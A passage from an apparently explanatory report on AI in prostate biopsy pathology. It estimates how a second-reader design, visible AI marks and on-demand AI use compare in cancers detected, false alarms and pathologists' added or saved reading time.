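Under plausible assumptions, preprocessing with visible results can perform better than a second reader or much worse. Even the worst of its three versions performs better than on-demand use by pathologists who rarely request the AI's analysis.

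The table cannot compare false alarms in the same way, because the 19 extra false positives are for the second reader and no study gives a matching figure for visible results in the same setting. Seeing the AI's marks early might lead pathologists to make more false-positive diagnoses if they accept the marks more readily, but a pathologist might also drop a false suspicion after seeing that the AI left the slide unmarked.

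### From slides to patients and working hours

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit to patients because, as with Paige Prostate, extra stains and a patient's other slides would catch some of the same cancers. At the rate in the hidden-results stage of the English study (2 detections in 321 cases), the algorithm would add two or three to the 400, not 14. The differences between the designs would presumably shrink too.

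False alarms are more common per case than per slide. If each biopsy had one slide, the second reader would flag about 77 of the 585 biopsies that pathologists had called benign. But Galen Second Read's specificity was only 46.9% for whole cases, which averaged 17 slides. At that rate, pathologists would have to reopen about 320 cases and look again at about 900 slides. They would find one cancer for every 23 reopened cases if they recovered 14 cancers, or one for roughly every 130 if they recovered only two or three.

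The extra reading time is smaller. At an assumed one minute per slide, 900 slides take 15 hours, while the first reading of all 17,000 slides takes 283 hours. The second reader would add about 5%, not counting stains, second opinions or the time to reopen a case.

Visible results might save much more time than that, or they might add time. In the early test of a Paige Prostate prototype, pathologists were 8 seconds faster per slide with the algorithm, which would save 38 hours over 17,000 slides. In the Utrecht trial, the median time was 27 seconds longer, which would add about 128 hours if it applied to every slide, although the difference was not statistically significant. The effect may also depend on the case mix. According to the European thoracic imaging guide, an algorithm shortened reading times for normal mammograms and slightly lengthened them for abnormal ones. If the same is true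 of biopsies, laboratories with many benign cases have the most to gain.

On-demand use adds reading time only when the pathologist asks for the AI, but they may then have to wait for the result. The algorithm that Saraf and colleagues tested took 45 to 60 seconds per slide, so they estimate 12 to 18 minutes for a case with 12 to 18 cores, excluding image upload. A pathologist with one doubtful slide might accept a minute's delay, but few would wait a quarter of an hour to check a whole case they already believe is benign.
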